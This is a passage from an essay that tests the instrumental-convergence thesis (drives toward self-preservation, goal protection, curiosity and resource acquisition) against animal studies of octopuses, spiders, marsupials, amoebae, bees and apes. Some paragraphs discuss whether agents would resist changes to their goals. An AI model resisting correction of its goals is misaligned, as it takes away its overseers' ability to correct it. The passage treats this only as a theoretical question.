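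These differences hardly matter for the universal reading. A solitary, intelligent animal starves with food in reach, so not every agent acts to keep itself alive. But the glands first turn off something narrower than a drive to live. The deep-sea mother still pushed crabs away, and a fasting mother may well defend herself against a predator. An octopus's self-preservation seems to consist of several separate tendencies, including hunger, and hormones can remove one while leaving others in place.

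The octopus mother is harder to explain under the conditional reading, which predicts that a drive lasts as long as it serves the agent's goals. She loses her drive to eat while her eggs still need her. Selection could still favor this timing on average if fasting doesn't harm the eggs, or if few mothers in the wild would live to breed again. That would support the conditional reading for selection, but not for the octopus herself, who shows no sign of checking whether she still needs to eat.

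### Goals that hormones rewrite

Omohundro and Bostrom also expected agents to protect their final goals from change. A female octopus's goals change when she reproduces. She hunts before mating, but a few weeks later she ignores food and guards her eggs. After Wodinsky's surgery, the same animal abandoned her eggs and began eating again. The surgery saved her life but defeated the goal she had while brooding, which was to protect the eggs.

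The mother's behavior after the surgery suggests that the hormones had changed her goals. Behavior can change without a change in goals, as when someone stops eating after a large meal. But if the hormones only altered how the octopus pursued a constant goal, such as raising young, she should have kept guarding her eggs after the surgery, when she could also eat. One could still say that her goal was always to guard eggs when the glands are active and to hunt when they are not. But anyone can describe any change of goals as a constant goal of this kind, so the description would fit whatever she did.

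If her goals do change, her failure to resist is still weak evidence against Omohundro and Bostrom. To resist, an octopus would have to foresee the change, understand that it threatened what she now wants, and have some way to prevent it. There is no evidence that she can foresee the change or understand the threat, and she can't remove her own optic glands. Avoiding males would not save her either, since unmated octopuses decline too. Nobody has tested whether an octopus would protect her goals if given the choice.

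In the *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, LeCun argued that machines should be much easier to control than people, because engineers will be able to change a machine's objective directly. People can shape one another's behaviour only from outside, through education and laws. The optic glands change the octopus's drives directly, and they show that this can succeed completely in an animal capable of learning and solving problems. But the octopus doesn't know that the change is coming, and Omohundro and Bostrom expected resistance from agents that foresee such a change.

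## Self-sacrifice outside insect societies: spiders, marsupials and amoebae

A worker bee that dies for the nest helps her relatives, while an octopus mother's decline helps her own young, if it helps anyone. Both kinds of self-sacrifice also occur in other organisms. Male redback spiders and male antechinuses (small Australian marsupials) die in ways that may increase the number of their own offspring, and some amoebae and wasp larvae die for relatives.

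### The redback's somersault

The Australian redback, *Latrodectus hasselti*, is a close relative of the black widow, and the male is much smaller than the female. University of Toronto Scarborough, where the biologist Maydianne Andrade studies redbacks, describes how they mate:

1. The male stands on the female's abdomen, facing the same way as she is, and inserts one of his two palps, the organs near his head that transfer sperm.
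2. A few seconds later he pivots on the palp into a headstand.
3. He flips over and lands with his back directly above her fangs. In most matings she pierces his abdomen and starts to digest him while he is still transferring sperm.

A female has two sperm stores, and each of the male's palps can fill only one, so he needs to mate with her twice. Boisseau, Wilder and Barry (2016) explain in *Sexual and nonsexual cannibalism have different effects on offspring performance* that a male who survives the first copulation usually withdraws after about 25 minutes, courts her again and returns. If she kills him before the second copulation, one store stays empty and he can lose half of his paternity to a later rival.

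A male redback puts himself on the female's fangs, but he also has a trait that helps him live until he has finished mating. During courtship, his abdomen narrows in the middle. The New York Times (2006) reports that Andrade and a student, Jeff Stoltz, gave males wounds like those a female inflicts, and that males with the narrowed abdomen survived longer and mated more successfully.

### What a male gains by dying

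To test whether males benefit from being eaten, Andrade gave females two males in succession and used genetic markers to identify each spiderling's father, according to a textbook passage quoted in Zuihitsu's *Redback Spiders and the Meaning of Life*. *Sexual selection for male sacrifice in the Australian redback spider* (Andrade, 1996) reported two advantages for males that were eaten: they copulated for longer and fertilised more eggs, and the female was more likely to reject the next male. According to The New York Times, eaten males mated for more than twice as long as survivors, and fathered twice as many offspring when the female also mated with other males. The extra time may help a male place the broken tip of his palp where it blocks later males' sperm.

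Boisseau and colleagues found a smaller difference in mating time, 16.0 minutes versus 10.3. They found no sign that eating a male made females less receptive, but their only test was to let a second male climb onto the female for 15 minutes without allowing him to mate.

A male redback spider that dies gives up any later matings, but he would probably have had none. Andrade (2003), in *Risky mate search and male self-sacrifice in redback spiders*, found that more than 80 per cent of males in the wild die without finding a potential mate. Males could expect fewer than one mating opportunity in a lifetime even if females never ate them. Females ate the male in 65 per cent of matings.

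Suppose a male fathers 50 offspring if he survives mating and the female also mates with a rival, but 100 if she eats him. To make up the missing 50, the survivor has to find another female and do equally well with her. If he has a 20 per cent chance of that, surviving adds an average of 0.2 × 50 = 10 offspring, far fewer than the 50 he would gain by being eaten.

This result depends on the male having rivals, though. If the female never mates again, he fathers all 100 offspring whether or not she eats him, and by dying he only loses his chance of another mate. The desert spider *Stegodyphus lineatus* is close to this case. *High male mate search costs and a female-biased sex ratio* reports that many males die while searching, but that females mate with only one male on average, and the males go on looking for more females. So a dangerous search alone doesn't make self-sacrifice worthwhile.

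In *Evidence for adaptive explanations of semelparity in animals*, Fisher and Salguero‐Gómez (2026) recount an objection by Jutta Schneider and Lutz Fromhage, who asked why males compete so intensely to keep rivals away from a female if males rarely find one. Both can be true if males outnumber available females. With twice as many males as available females, an average of 0.8 matings per male means 1.6 per female.

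In *Neutral fitness outcomes contradict inferences of sexual ‘coercion’*, 94 per cent of redback males somersaulted when mating with adult females, but only 12 per cent did so in their first copulation with immature ones. The immature females never killed a male, and 88 per cent of the males that mated with them managed a second copulation, compared with 75 per cent of those that mated with adults. Males mostly kept away from the fangs when they had less to gain from being eaten, as expected if their self-sacrifice is conditional.

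But the male seems to follow a simple rule. In *Crossing experiments suggest a simple genetic basis of complex male self-sacrifice phenotypes*, Uludağ, Ivanov and colleagues (2026) note that redback males also somersault when they mate with females of a New Zealand species, *Latrodectus katipo*, which nobody has seen eat a somersaulting male. *Katipo* males do not somersault, although the two species separated only about 100,000 years ago. Uludağ and colleagues mated hybrid females with males of each species. If a single recessive gene on the X chromosome controls the somersault, about half the sons in each group should perform it, and 31 of 55 did in one group and 18 of 49 in the other. A cluster of neighbouring genes could be responsible instead, but either way a small genetic change seems enough to make a male offer himself to the female or to stop him.

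### Males that try to escape

In most species whose females eat their mates, the males try to get away. The New York Times describes an experiment on Chinese mantises by William Brown and Jonathan Lelito, who reasoned that a willing victim would walk straight up to a hungry female. The males approached more slowly, jumped on from farther away and waited longer before getting off when the female was hungry than when she was well fed.

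Males of the orb-web spider *Argiope bruennichi* usually die too, but they can avoid this by mating with a female while she is moulting and can hardly move. Uhl, Zimmer and colleagues (2015), in *Exploiting a moment of weakness*, found that 97 per cent of males survived these matings, compared with 20 per cent in ordinary ones, and fathered a similar share of offspring. In ordinary matings, Schneider, Fromhage and Uhl found that males escape only if they finish within about eight seconds on average. *Male copulation frequency, sperm competition and genital damage* reports that females of another orb-web spider, *Nephila plumipes*, often eat males that gain no obvious paternity from being eaten. We therefore can't infer self-sacrifice from how often males die. We have to look at what they do and what they gain.

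The male dark fishing spider curls up and dies as he mates, without being attacked, and the female eats him. *Ultimate sacrifice* (Washburn 2016) reports that females that ate their mates had nearly twice as many spiderlings as females that researchers stopped from doing so, and that the young grew nearly 20 per cent larger. His body seems to benefit his offspring as food. A male redback's body probably benefits his offspring less, since Boisseau and colleagues found that females that ate a mate did not lay more eggs, although their young survived better when they had food.

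Such deaths seem to have evolved separately in different spiders. Fisher and Salguero‐Gómez count at least seven origins of males that breed once and die. According to Uludağ and colleagues, males somersault in only 2 of the 31 widow species. *Does female control and male mating system predict courtship investment* reports a laboratory comparison in which all 13 redbacks that mated somersaulted, as did 7 of 8 brown widows, but none of the 10 male black widows (*Latrodectus mactans*) did. The black widow females ate none of their mates.

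### Marsupials that live for one mating season

Male antechinuses breed in one season and then die, as octopuses do. According to Fisher and Salguero‐Gómez, the males mate over a few days at about 11 months old, in copulations that last 12 to 14 hours each. Within two or three weeks, every male in the population is dead. Rising testosterone at maturity sets off an uncontrolled release of stress hormones, which keeps the males active without food or sleep but destroys their immune systems, breaks down their muscles and causes internal bleeding. Exhaustion from mating can't be the whole cause, because males die no matter how often they mate, and only castrated males can survive.

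One explanation is that the insects antechinuses eat are most plentiful at one time of year, so females all breed at once and males have only a short period to compete. Another is that females mate with several males, whose sperm then compete, so a male that puts all its energy into mating fathers more young. A comparison of 52 species of insect-eating marsupials supported parts of both. Breeding seasons were shorter where prey was more predictable, and fewer males survived in species with large testes and long copulations, which are signs of intense sperm competition. The comparison alone can't show which of these caused the others.

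Female antechinuses live in the same places as the males and even share nests with them, yet they can survive for two years and breed twice. This is evidence against the idea that the males would soon have died anyway, so Fisher and Salguero‐Gómez think competition for paternity drove the male die-off. If so, male antechinuses differ from male redbacks, which lose little by dying because searching for another mate is so dangerous.

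A male antechinus stops looking after himself while he mates, and the hormones that make this possible kill him, but he does nothing comparable to a male spider climbing onto a female's fangs. He is better evidence that selection can favor reproduction over a long life than that an animal can seek its own death. Fisher and Salguero‐Gómez found reports of semelparity, which means breeding once and then dying, in only about 5,000 of the million named animal species, although nobody has studied most of the others closely enough to know.

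### Amoebae that die to make a stalk

*Dictyostelium discoideum* is a single-celled amoeba that lives in soil and eats bacteria. When the amoebae starve, they gather by following a chemical and build a structure called a fruiting body. About 80 per cent of the cells become spores, while the other 20 per cent die and form a stalk (Walker, Sherpa and colleagues, 2023, *Parallel evolution of the G protein-coupled receptor GrlG*). The stalk lifts the spores off the ground, which helps them spread.

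If the cells are all clones, their relatedness is 1. Without a stalk, 100 cells could make 100 spores. With one they make 80, so the stalk is worthwhile only if each spore does more than 25 per cent better, since 80 × 1.25 = 100. If a few cells of another strain join in and all become spores, they benefit from a stalk that others died to build, and leave 25 per cent more spores per cell than the strain that built it. Biologists call a strain a cheater if it contributes more than its share to the spores. Some cheaters can still build a normal fruiting body alone, while others, called obligate cheaters, need a different strain to exploit.

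Cheaters should spread where different clones mix and fail where cells mostly meet their own clones. Walker and colleagues describe a test of the first case, in which researchers grew 24 lines of amoebae from one strain for 31 rounds, or about 290 generations. After each round they collected the spores, mixed them thoroughly and put a million on a fresh plate, so a new mutant usually landed among cells it could exploit. By the end, 19 of the 24 lines cheated their ancestor. On average, 31 per cent of the clones in a line could no longer make a fruiting body, and in one line 69 per cent couldn't. When the researchers mixed these clones with the ancestor, spore production fell rapidly as the clones' share increased.

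The mutants might have spread simply because they ate or divided faster. To check, Walker and colleagues ran a similar experiment in which the amoebae never reached the multicellular stage. The clones that couldn't make fruiting bodies hardly increased, so their advantage probably came from cheating.

In the wild, the amoebae in a fruiting body are usually close relatives, and researchers have found no obligate cheaters there. An obligate cheater would mostly meet its own clones and have no other amoebae to build a stalk for it. *Cheating does not explain selective differences at high and low relatedness* discusses two ways relatedness could stay high: amoebae may not travel far from their relatives, and genetically different strains tend to separate when they gather, probably with the help of surface proteins. In that study, strains differed in how well they fared at high and low relatedness,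 but cheating was not the reason, so relatedness can evidently affect strains' success in other ways.

The experiment with 24 lines had no matching lines at high relatedness. Bastiaans, Debets and Aanen (2016) made that comparison in the fungus *Neurospora crassa*, in *Experimental evolution reveals that high relatedness protects multicellular cooperation from cheaters*. They used one variant that could fuse with other individuals (low relatedness) and one that could not (high relatedness). Spore yield fell to about a third in the lines that could fuse, because cheaters spread, while cooperation remained high in the others. This is stronger evidence for Hamilton's rule than most of the insect cases, because the researchers changed relatedness themselves and observed the effect on cooperation.

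The male redback, by contrast, doesn't need to be related to the female or to his rivals for his death to spread his genes, because the offspring that benefit are his own. A stalk cell leaves no offspring, so its death can spread its genes only if the spores carry them too.

### Wasp larvae that die and wasp larvae that are killed

The parasitic wasp *Copidosoma floridanum* has a nervous system, and its eggs produce clones. A female usually lays one male and one female egg inside a moth egg, according to *Mass killing by female soldier larvae is adaptive for the killed male* (Otsuki, Uka and colleagues, 2019). Each wasp egg divides into 1,000 to 2,000 genetically identical embryos, which develop inside the caterpillar. Most can grow into adults, but some become soldiers that attack rival parasites and die inside the caterpillar without breeding.

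With a relatedness of 1, Hamilton's rule becomes *B* > *C*. Selection favors a soldier's death if it lets her clones produce even slightly more additional offspring than she could have produced herself. Bostrom expected self-preservation to weaken in an agent that can make exact copies of itself. These larvae come close to that, although only their genes are identical.

Female soldiers also kill most of their brothers. Only about 2 to 6 per cent of the adults that emerge from mixed broods are male, so Otsuki and colleagues estimate that 94 to 98 per cent of the males die. They argue that this benefits even the dead males. The adults mate with their siblings as soon as they emerge, so a few males can fertilise all the females, and every extra male takes food and space that a female could have used. In a brood of 2,000, 96 males are enough if each can mate with 20 females, and 40 are enough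 if each can mate with 50. Their counts suggest 40 to 120 males per brood, which is close to these figures, but the agreement is weakened because they assumed how many females a male can fertilise rather than measuring it.

A benefit to the males' genes doesn't make their deaths self-sacrifice. The soldiers attack them, and the males often hide in the caterpillar's fat. Otsuki and colleagues suggest that they hide because a few need to survive, but larvae trying to save themselves would also hide. The soldier has more to gain from the killing, because her relatedness to a brother is only 0.25, while her sisters from the same egg are her clones. Miodrag Grbić, Paul Ode and Michael Strand, who discovered the killing, saw it as conflict, since a surviving male might also find mates elsewhere. Otsuki and colleagues reply that such matings are too rare to matter.

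So only the soldiers count as sacrificing themselves, and even they may die because they can't develop any further rather than because of anything they do. The killed males show that selection can favour an animal's death even when the animal tries to avoid it.

### Whether an amoeba is an agent

A stalk cell's death can count against a claim about agents even though the cell has no brain or nerves. An amoeba hunts bacteria, responds to starvation and moves towards other amoebae, which is enough to make it an agent in the broad sense. Omohundro counted even bacteria as agents. An amoeba is also harder than a skin cell to dismiss as part of something larger, because it lives alone for most of its life.

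The argument against counting the amoeba is that chemistry may explain all of this behaviour without any goal. A cell that crawls towards a chemical need not represent what it will find there, and a cell that becomes part of a stalk may not choose to die, just as a leaf does not choose to fall. If an agent must be able to compare possible outcomes, the amoeba's death is irrelevant to the thesis.

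That standard might exclude the redback too. Andrade told University of Toronto Magazine that the word "deliberately", used in a description of the male's behaviour, was shorthand and "not meant to imply cognition". A male that somersaults for a *katipo* female does not realise that she won't eat him. If the thesis applies only to agents that reason about their own deaths, it excludes spiders and amoebae, along with most of the animals that flee from predators. Defenders of the thesis might want to count those fleeing animals as evidence for it.

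If an agent must have a nervous system, the amoebae and the fungus don't count, but the spiders, marsupials and wasps do. The universal reading would still fail, because redback males put themselves on the female's fangs. The conditional reading would lose more, because the amoebae and the fungus are the cases here in which researchers changed relatedness and watched cooperation break down. Nobody has yet raised bees or termites among non-relatives for hundreds of generations to see whether they stop dying for the nest. Even if the amoebae and the fungus are not agents, they can be evidence about what selection favours, but not about what an agent would work out for itself.

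## Curiosity in reptiles, apes, octopuses and bees

Some spiders die for their offspring and some termites die for their colony, which shows that agents can lack a drive to survive. Agents might still share a drive to learn, as Omohundro and Bostrom expected. This drive is easier to test than self-sacrifice because an experimenter can put an unfamiliar object in front of almost any animal and time how long the animal attends to it.

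### Curiosity, foraging and play

Curiosity means seeking information without an immediate reward such as food, a mate or safety. A bee that lands on an unfamiliar flower may only be after nectar, and a cat that bats the same ball every evening learns very little about it. Both might look curious, but neither clearly is, so researchers need different measures for different behaviours.

| Behaviour | What the animal gains | How researchers can measure it |
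|---|---|---|
| Exploring for food | Better meals soon | Visits to new feeding places, especially when the animal is hungry or its usual food varies |
| Neophobia (avoiding new things) | Safety | Delay before the animal approaches a new object or eats beside it |
| Curiosity | Information | Time spent looking at or handling a new object that brings no reward |
| Play | The activity seems to be its own reward | Repeated, varied actions by a relaxed animal, often with an object it already knows |

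An animal that ignores a new object may be afraid of it or just not interested. Forss, Motes-Rodrigo and colleagues (2021), in *Captivity and habituation to humans raise curiosity in vervet monkeys*, therefore use "curiosity" to mean low neophobia (fear of new things) combined with a strong interest in exploring new things. Observers also can't always tell play from exploration, so Laumer, Kansal and colleagues (2025) counted play with objects as exploration in *Wild and zoo-housed orangutans differ in how they explore objects*.

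Psychologists distinguish perceptual curiosity, an attraction to new things, from epistemic curiosity, the pursuit of information for its own sake. According to Smith, Lambert and colleagues (2025), in *Epistemic Curiosity in Kea Parrots and Human Children*, epistemic curiosity is easiest to recognise when the animal's external reward stays the same throughout the test. Otherwise, the animal may be investigating to get the reward.

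### When a day's exploration pays

The value of information to an agent is how much it improves the agent's decisions, so we can calculate when an animal should look for it. Suppose an animal knows a patch that yields 10 units of food a day. Another patch, which it has never visited, has a 0.3 probability of yielding 20 units a day and otherwise yields nothing. The expected yield of the unvisited patch is 0.3 × 20 = 6 units a day, so an animal with one day to live should stay at the patch it knows.

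An animal with longer to live can spend one day at the unknown patch and then feed at whichever patch is better. It expects 6 units on the first day. On each later day it gets 20 with a probability of 0.3 and 10 with a probability of 0.7, which averages 13. Over *n* days, the trial yields

6 + 13 × (*n* − 1)

while staying yields 10 × *n*. The trial is better if the animal has three or more days to live.

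Now suppose the unknown patch is dangerous, and the animal dies at the end of the trial day with probability *q*. It still gets its 6 units on the first day, but it survives to the later days with probability 1 − *q*, so the trial yields an average of 6 + 13 × (*n* − 1) × (1 − *q*) units.

| Days left | Food from staying | Food from a safe trial | The trial pays if the risk of death is below |
|---|---|---|---|
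| 2 | 20 | 19 | It never pays |
| 3 | 30 | 32 | 8% |
| 5 | 50 | 58 | 15% |
| 10 | 100 | 123 | 20% |
| 30 | 300 | 383 | 22% |

The animal should never accept a risk much above 23 per cent, however long it has left to live, because it is risking 10 units a day to get an average of 13.

By this reasoning, animals should explore more when they are young and when their surroundings are safe. They shouldn't explore at all if a keeper brings them the same meals every day, because knowing about the second patch would not help them.

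### Novel objects at the zoo

In *Curiosity in Zoo Animals* (1966), Stephen Glickman and Richard Sroges compared how more than 200 zoo animals from more than 100 species responded to the same kinds of object. They gave the animals wooden blocks, steel chains, wooden dowels, rubber tubing and a crumpled ball of white paper, roughly scaled to the size of the animal. They recorded how the animals looked at and touched the objects, ignoring accidental contact. Improbable Research's *How curious is the kangaroo (and other animals)* (2015) describes the study.

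A smaller study of big cats, Glickman and van Laer's *The Development of Curiosity Within the Genus Panthera* (1964), shows how the scoring worked. They left each set of objects in the cage for six minutes, divided into 72 five-second periods, and gave the animal a point for each period in which it turned towards an object or deliberately touched it.

In the larger study, primates were by far the most curious. *Control and complexity in novel object enrichment* notes that carnivores also investigated more than herbivores. Most reptiles were indifferent, though one Orinoco crocodile lunged at, pushed and bit everything. No kangaroo scored above 6 for any object except the paper, which two males chewed. If the scale was the same as for the big cats, a 6 means the kangaroo paid attention for at most half a minute.

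The ranking may depend heavily on the choice of objects. Glickman and van Laer's six adult tigers, leopards and jaguars scored an average of 45.3 for the blocks and 41.5 for the rubber tubing, but only 5.3 for the chains and 1.8 for the paper. With paper alone, the adult cats would have looked as indifferent as the kangaroos. The cats also handled the objects with the movements they use to catch and eat prey, and grazing animals don't use their mouths and feet that way. In *Curious creatures*, a later study of zoo animals, Barbary sheep and red-tailed black cockatoos did not touch the objects. They may have lacked curiosity, or the objects may not have interested them.

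Reptiles have a further disadvantage because their body temperature depends on their surroundings and they are sluggish when cool. Six minutes may be too short for an animal that needs to warm up first. VIN's *Reptile Behavior, Enrichment, and Training* adds that researchers have tended to judge reptiles by the standards of mammals. European wall lizards explored more when experimenters gave them basking platforms, a feeding device or the scents of other lizards. The platforms and feeding device offered warmth and food, so the motive there may not have been curiosity, but the scents are closer to a fair test of it.

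Reptiles notice novelty. In a 2023 study by Szabo and Ringler, included in the Animal Welfare Institute's research list *Reptile*, geckos hesitated to attack unfamiliar prey, to feed near objects and to enter a new space. A reptile that ignores a piece of chain may therefore be wary of it. Some reptiles may also play. According to the National Institute for Play's *Problem of reptile play*, the psychologist Gordon Burghardt reported play-like behaviour in a captive soft-shelled turtle.

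Glickman and Sroges studied a little over 200 animals from more than 100 species, an average of only about two per species, and nobody had repeated the study by 2015. Their results are good evidence that responses to new objects vary widely among captive animals, but weak evidence that reptiles as a group lack curiosity.

The big cats' scores also changed with age, though not quite as the calculation predicts. Cubs of 4 to 6 weeks averaged 5.8 out of 72, those of 8 to 13 weeks averaged 31.7, and those of 15 to 24 weeks averaged 66.0. Adults averaged 22.8. The drop in adulthood fits the idea that information is worth more to an animal with longer to use it. The youngest cubs probably scored low because half of them fell asleep during the tests.

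### Octopuses with bottles and Lego

An octopus's mother dies around the time it hatches, so it has to learn without her and has more reason to investigate things for itself. Roland Anderson, a marine biologist at the Seattle Aquarium, filled an old pill bottle with water, glued it shut and put it in a tank with an octopus. He told Discover, in the article *Octoplay*, that the octopus first brought the bottle to its mouth and then gently pushed it away with a squirt of water.

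Anderson and the psychologist Jennifer Mather wanted to know whether behaviour like this was play. Literary Hub's *“She’s Bouncing the Ball!” On the Uncanny Way Octopuses Play* reports that they tested five male and three female giant Pacific octopuses, all two to three years old. An animal that explores a new object normally habituates, losing interest as the object becomes familiar. Mather and Anderson thought that play might appear between exploration and habituation. Mather later summed up their 1999 results by saying that octopuses do not always habituate to a floating object and may instead play with it in a simple way.

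In *Exploration and habituation in intact free moving Octopus vulgaris*, Kuba, Byrne and colleagues (2006) gave 14 common octopuses two Lego objects and two kinds of food in their home tanks. They had fed the octopuses either 2 or 24 hours earlier, to see whether hunger affected exploration. The octopuses lost interest within each trial, but only five showed a significant loss of interest from one trial to the next.

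In a seven-day test of 14 common octopuses, again with Lego and food, nine showed play-like behaviour with the Lego, mostly on days three to six, after they had explored it. Octopuses that were only looking for food should have given up on the plastic blocks by then. Hungry octopuses should also have handled the blocks more than well-fed ones, but the researchers found no significant effect of hunger. With only 14 animals, they could easily have missed an effect.

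The octopuses that squirted water at a floating bottle may also have been trying to get rid of it, and would have had to squirt again whenever it drifted back. Even if the octopuses were playing, most of the play with the Lego began after it was no longer new. This makes the play weaker evidence of information seeking than the first inspection, when an octopus brings an object to its mouth, but even then the octopus may only be checking whether the object is food.

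### Bumblebees that roll balls

The evidence from bumblebees is clearer because the experimenters had more animals and better controls. In *Do bumble bees play?*, Galpayage Dona, Solvi and colleagues (2022) connected a nest to a box with sugar solution and pollen at the far end. A clear path led to the food, with nine small, loose wooden balls on one side and nine balls stuck to the floor on the other. The bees could reach the food without touching any of the balls.

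Over 18 days, with three hours of access a day, 45 bees rolled balls 910 times, and one bee accounted for 117 of those rolls. Before their first roll, the bees entered the area with loose balls about as often as the area with fixed balls (118 times and 99 times). Afterwards they entered the loose-ball area 1,467 times and the fixed-ball area 952 times, so they seem to have been attracted by the chance to roll a ball as well as by the sight of one.

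The researchers considered several practical reasons for rolling:

- **Food.** No bee put out its tongue or bit a ball, as it would on a flower, and most bees went on rolling balls on later days after they had found the food. Rolling also increased for several days before it declined, whereas a search that never found food should have stopped quickly.
- **Clearing up.** The balls were well outside the nest and not in the way. Bees rolled them in all directions, including towards the path.
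- **Mating.** Males rolled balls 330 times, but never extended their genitals while doing so. The researchers saw only 16 mating attempts, all with female bees.

Another experiment tested whether bees find rolling balls rewarding. For two days, 42 bees reached their food through a chamber that was sometimes blue and sometimes yellow, and it contained balls only when it was one of those colours. The researchers then let each bee choose between two empty chambers, with screens at the entrances so that she couldn't see inside. Bees tended to prefer yellow, but rolling balls in a chamber of one colour made them more likely to choose that colour. If the balls had made no difference, chance would have produced an effect at least this large about one time in 38.

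In a ten-day experiment, bees that were at most three days old at the start rolled balls 11 times on average, compared with 4 times for bees that were at least ten days old. Ball rolling peaks at about the age when the memory-forming parts of a bumblebee's brain change most readily. It might therefore prepare young bees to handle flowers, although nobody has tested this.

Galpayage Dona and colleagues could not rule out that the bees rolled balls because the laboratory gave them too little stimulation, and they had no observations of bees playing in the wild. Gibbons, Versace and colleagues call the rolling "play-like" in *Reassessment confirms motivational trade-offs and modulation of nociception in bumble bees*, a 2026 reply to critics of another experiment. They treat the behavior as consistent with emotion-like states in bees, but not as proof that bees are sentient.

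A bee that rolls the same kind of ball for the hundredth time learns very little about balls. The experiment is good evidence that an insect can find an activity rewarding without food or a mate, but not that it wants information. When bumblebees need information, they seem to look for it selectively. Galpayage Dona and colleagues note that once bumblebees have found a source of nectar, they usually fly straight to it and rarely explore elsewhere. The researchers also cite a 2013 study by Keasar, Motro and Shmida, which found that bumblebees are more willing to try a new type of flower when rewards vary over time. The patch calculation predicts this, because a bee with a steady supply has less to gain from trying something new.

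### Orangutans in the forest and in the zoo

Primates scored highest in Glickman and Sroges's zoo tests, but zoo animals may be unusually curious. Several studies had suggested that wild primates are cautious about new things before Forss, Schuppli and colleagues (2015) published *Contrasting responses to novelty by wild and captive orangutans*. The Atlantic's *Captive Orangutans Are Curious (But Wild Ones Are Not)* (2018) reports that the University of Zurich team spent several years confirming this in dozens of orangutans. Wild ones avoided unfamiliar things that captive ones readily explored. Carel van Schaik, who worked with Forss, called the curiosity of wild orangutans a "dormant potential".

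A wild ape that handles or eats something new may come to harm, and Forss (2019), in *Differences in novel food response between Pongo*, attributes the lower neophobia of captive apes to their safer surroundings. Forss attributes their greater curiosity, however, to their relationships with people, citing work by Damerius and colleagues. *The reluctant innovator* suggests that zoo orangutans explore because they expect to be safe, live with more companions, and have people around who encourage and reward them.

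Laumer and colleagues tried to separate curiosity from fear by recording how orangutans handled things they came across every day. They compared wild orangutans in Sumatra with orangutans in four German and Swiss zoos, using about 12,000 episodes of exploration that did not include feeding.

| | Wild orangutans | Zoo orangutans |
|---|---|---|
| How often they explored objects | Less | More |
| Typical length of an episode | 30 seconds | 30 seconds |
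| Different exploratory actions seen | 63 | 123 |
| Of these, actions involving tools | 3 | 13 |

Zoos contain toys and other objects that forests do not, but zoo orangutans also used a greater variety of actions than wild ones on natural objects found in both places. Fear of novelty can't explain the difference, because the objects were mostly familiar. The difference could still arise because wild orangutans live mainly in trees and need their hands to hold on, while zoo orangutans spend more time on the ground with both hands free.

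The need to find food seems to limit exploration. Wild orangutans explored most at two to three years old, while they were still suckling, and hardly at all from about eight, when they had to feed themselves. Zoo orangutans still explored often at that age. Laumer and colleagues also cite a study in which wild orangutans looked at new objects more when food was plentiful. In the patch example, an animal loses part of a day's food by making a trial, which matters less when food is easy to find.

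The example can't explain everything about the zoo orangutans, though. Exploring is safer and easier in a zoo, but it is also less useful, because keepers provide meals whatever the orangutan finds out. Keepers may sometimes reward exploration, but an animal that only wanted useful information should still have less reason to explore in a zoo than in a forest. Zoo orangutans explore more, which suggests they have a built-in drive to explore when safe and well fed. In the forest, this drive would make orangutans explore when it was safest and easiest, and what they learned could be useful for decades. In the zoo, the drive persists even though exploring is much less useful, just as a squirrel kept in a heated room still has the urge to bury nuts.

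Wild orangutans can also learn from one another, which is easier than exploring alone. According to *The reluctant innovator*, they get virtually all their learned skills through exploration that other orangutans prompt, and new skills spread well from one animal to another. A young orangutan that handles what its mother handles benefits from what she has already learned. Bostrom expected the drive for knowledge to weaken when an agent can rely on an expert in this way.

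Captivity affects curiosity in vervet monkeys as well as orangutans. Forss and colleagues gave eight new things to seven groups of wild and captive vervets, and found that captivity and familiarity with humans both increased curiosity. A zoo test can therefore show that a species is capable of curiosity, but not how curious its members usually are.

### Information for its own sake

An animal may be interested in a new object only because it is new, so Smith and colleagues tested whether animals want to know why something familiar has stopped working. They compared kea, New Zealand parrots known for their curiosity, with three-year-old children.

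Seventeen kea learned to push a wooden tool into a box, which moved an arm from under a tray and dropped a peanut. In half of the later trials, the researchers secretly disconnected the arm so that the tray stayed up. They then put a peanut in the usual place, so the bird got the same reward whether or not the box worked. For the next 30 seconds, the bird could do as it liked, including peek into the side of the box. A bird that wanted to understand the failure should have peeked more often when the box was broken.

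A larger share of the kea than of the children peeked, but only the children were significantly more likely to peek when the box had failed, especially when the researcher was absent. The kea seem to have been interested in the box rather than in why it had stopped working. They may also have understood too little about the mechanism to be surprised, or found the box so interesting that a failure made no difference.

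Earlier experiments had not kept the reward constant. Povinelli and Dunphy-Lelii (2001) trained chimpanzees and children to stand a block upright for a reward, then gave them a block that looked identical but would not stand up. The children inspected the faulty block more closely than the normal one, while the chimpanzees did not. Smith and colleagues point out that this result is weak evidence about epistemic curiosity, because a block that fell over earned no reward. In another experiment, dogs played more with a ball after watching it do something apparently impossible. They may have wanted to know how this happened, or the surprise may have drawn their attention to the ball.

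There is therefore little clear evidence that animals want information for its own sake, even in species that handle everything within reach. Attraction to new things is better established, but it varies too much to be a drive that all agents share. It is weaker in adult big cats than in older cubs, and orangutans of the same species can ignore new things in the forest but explore them eagerly in zoos.

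Exploring when information is useful and easy to get seems much more widespread. Bumblebees try new flowers when their rewards vary, and wild orangutans look at new objects more when food is plentiful. The last common ancestor of bees and apes lived more than 500 million years ago and probably had a very simple nervous system. Much of this flexibility therefore likely evolved separately, which suggests a general evolutionary pressure. But the same pressure can favour leaving new things alone, as wild orangutans mostly do despite being among the most intelligent animals tested.

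## How much food, territory and rank animals seek

Omohundro and Bostrom expected agents to gather resources as well as information. For an animal, resource seeking means acquiring more food, space, stores or control than it currently needs, so eating out of hunger does not count. The more useful cases are animals that keep acquiring resources when they already have enough for the day, and animals that stop when they could get more.

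### Animals that store food

Clark's nutcracker, a North American relative of the crow, gets an estimated 70 to 100 per cent of its winter diet from food it stored earlier. For the willow tit, a small bird of northern forests, estimates range from 25 to 85 per cent. A honeybee colony in a cold climate needs roughly 20 kilograms of honey to survive the winter, and it may store far more if a beekeeper gives it the space.

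Daw, Beheim and Wascher (2025) point out in *Evolutionary drivers of caching behaviour in corvids* that food storing has evolved repeatedly in both vertebrates and invertebrates. So many separate origins suggest a general pressure to store food, but only under certain conditions. One is that food is scarce at some times and not others. Careau (2007) notes that hoarding is usually more common at high latitudes, where the seasons differ most. The food must also last in storage. *Fox Squirrels Match Food Assessment and Cache Effort* notes that storing food is riskier than eating it at once, because a stored nut may spoil, the squirrel may forget it, or another animal may steal it.

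Theft matters most in theory. In 1978 Andersson and Krebs used game theory to show that hoarding can evolve only if the hoarder is more likely than other animals to recover what it stored. A simple version of the argument starts with a flock in which each hoarder stores one item. The item costs *c* to store and is worth *v* in winter. The hoarder finds it again with probability *h*, and any other given bird finds it with probability *t*. A bird that stores nothing avoids the cost and can still search for everyone else's food. The hoarder therefore does better than the freeloader only when

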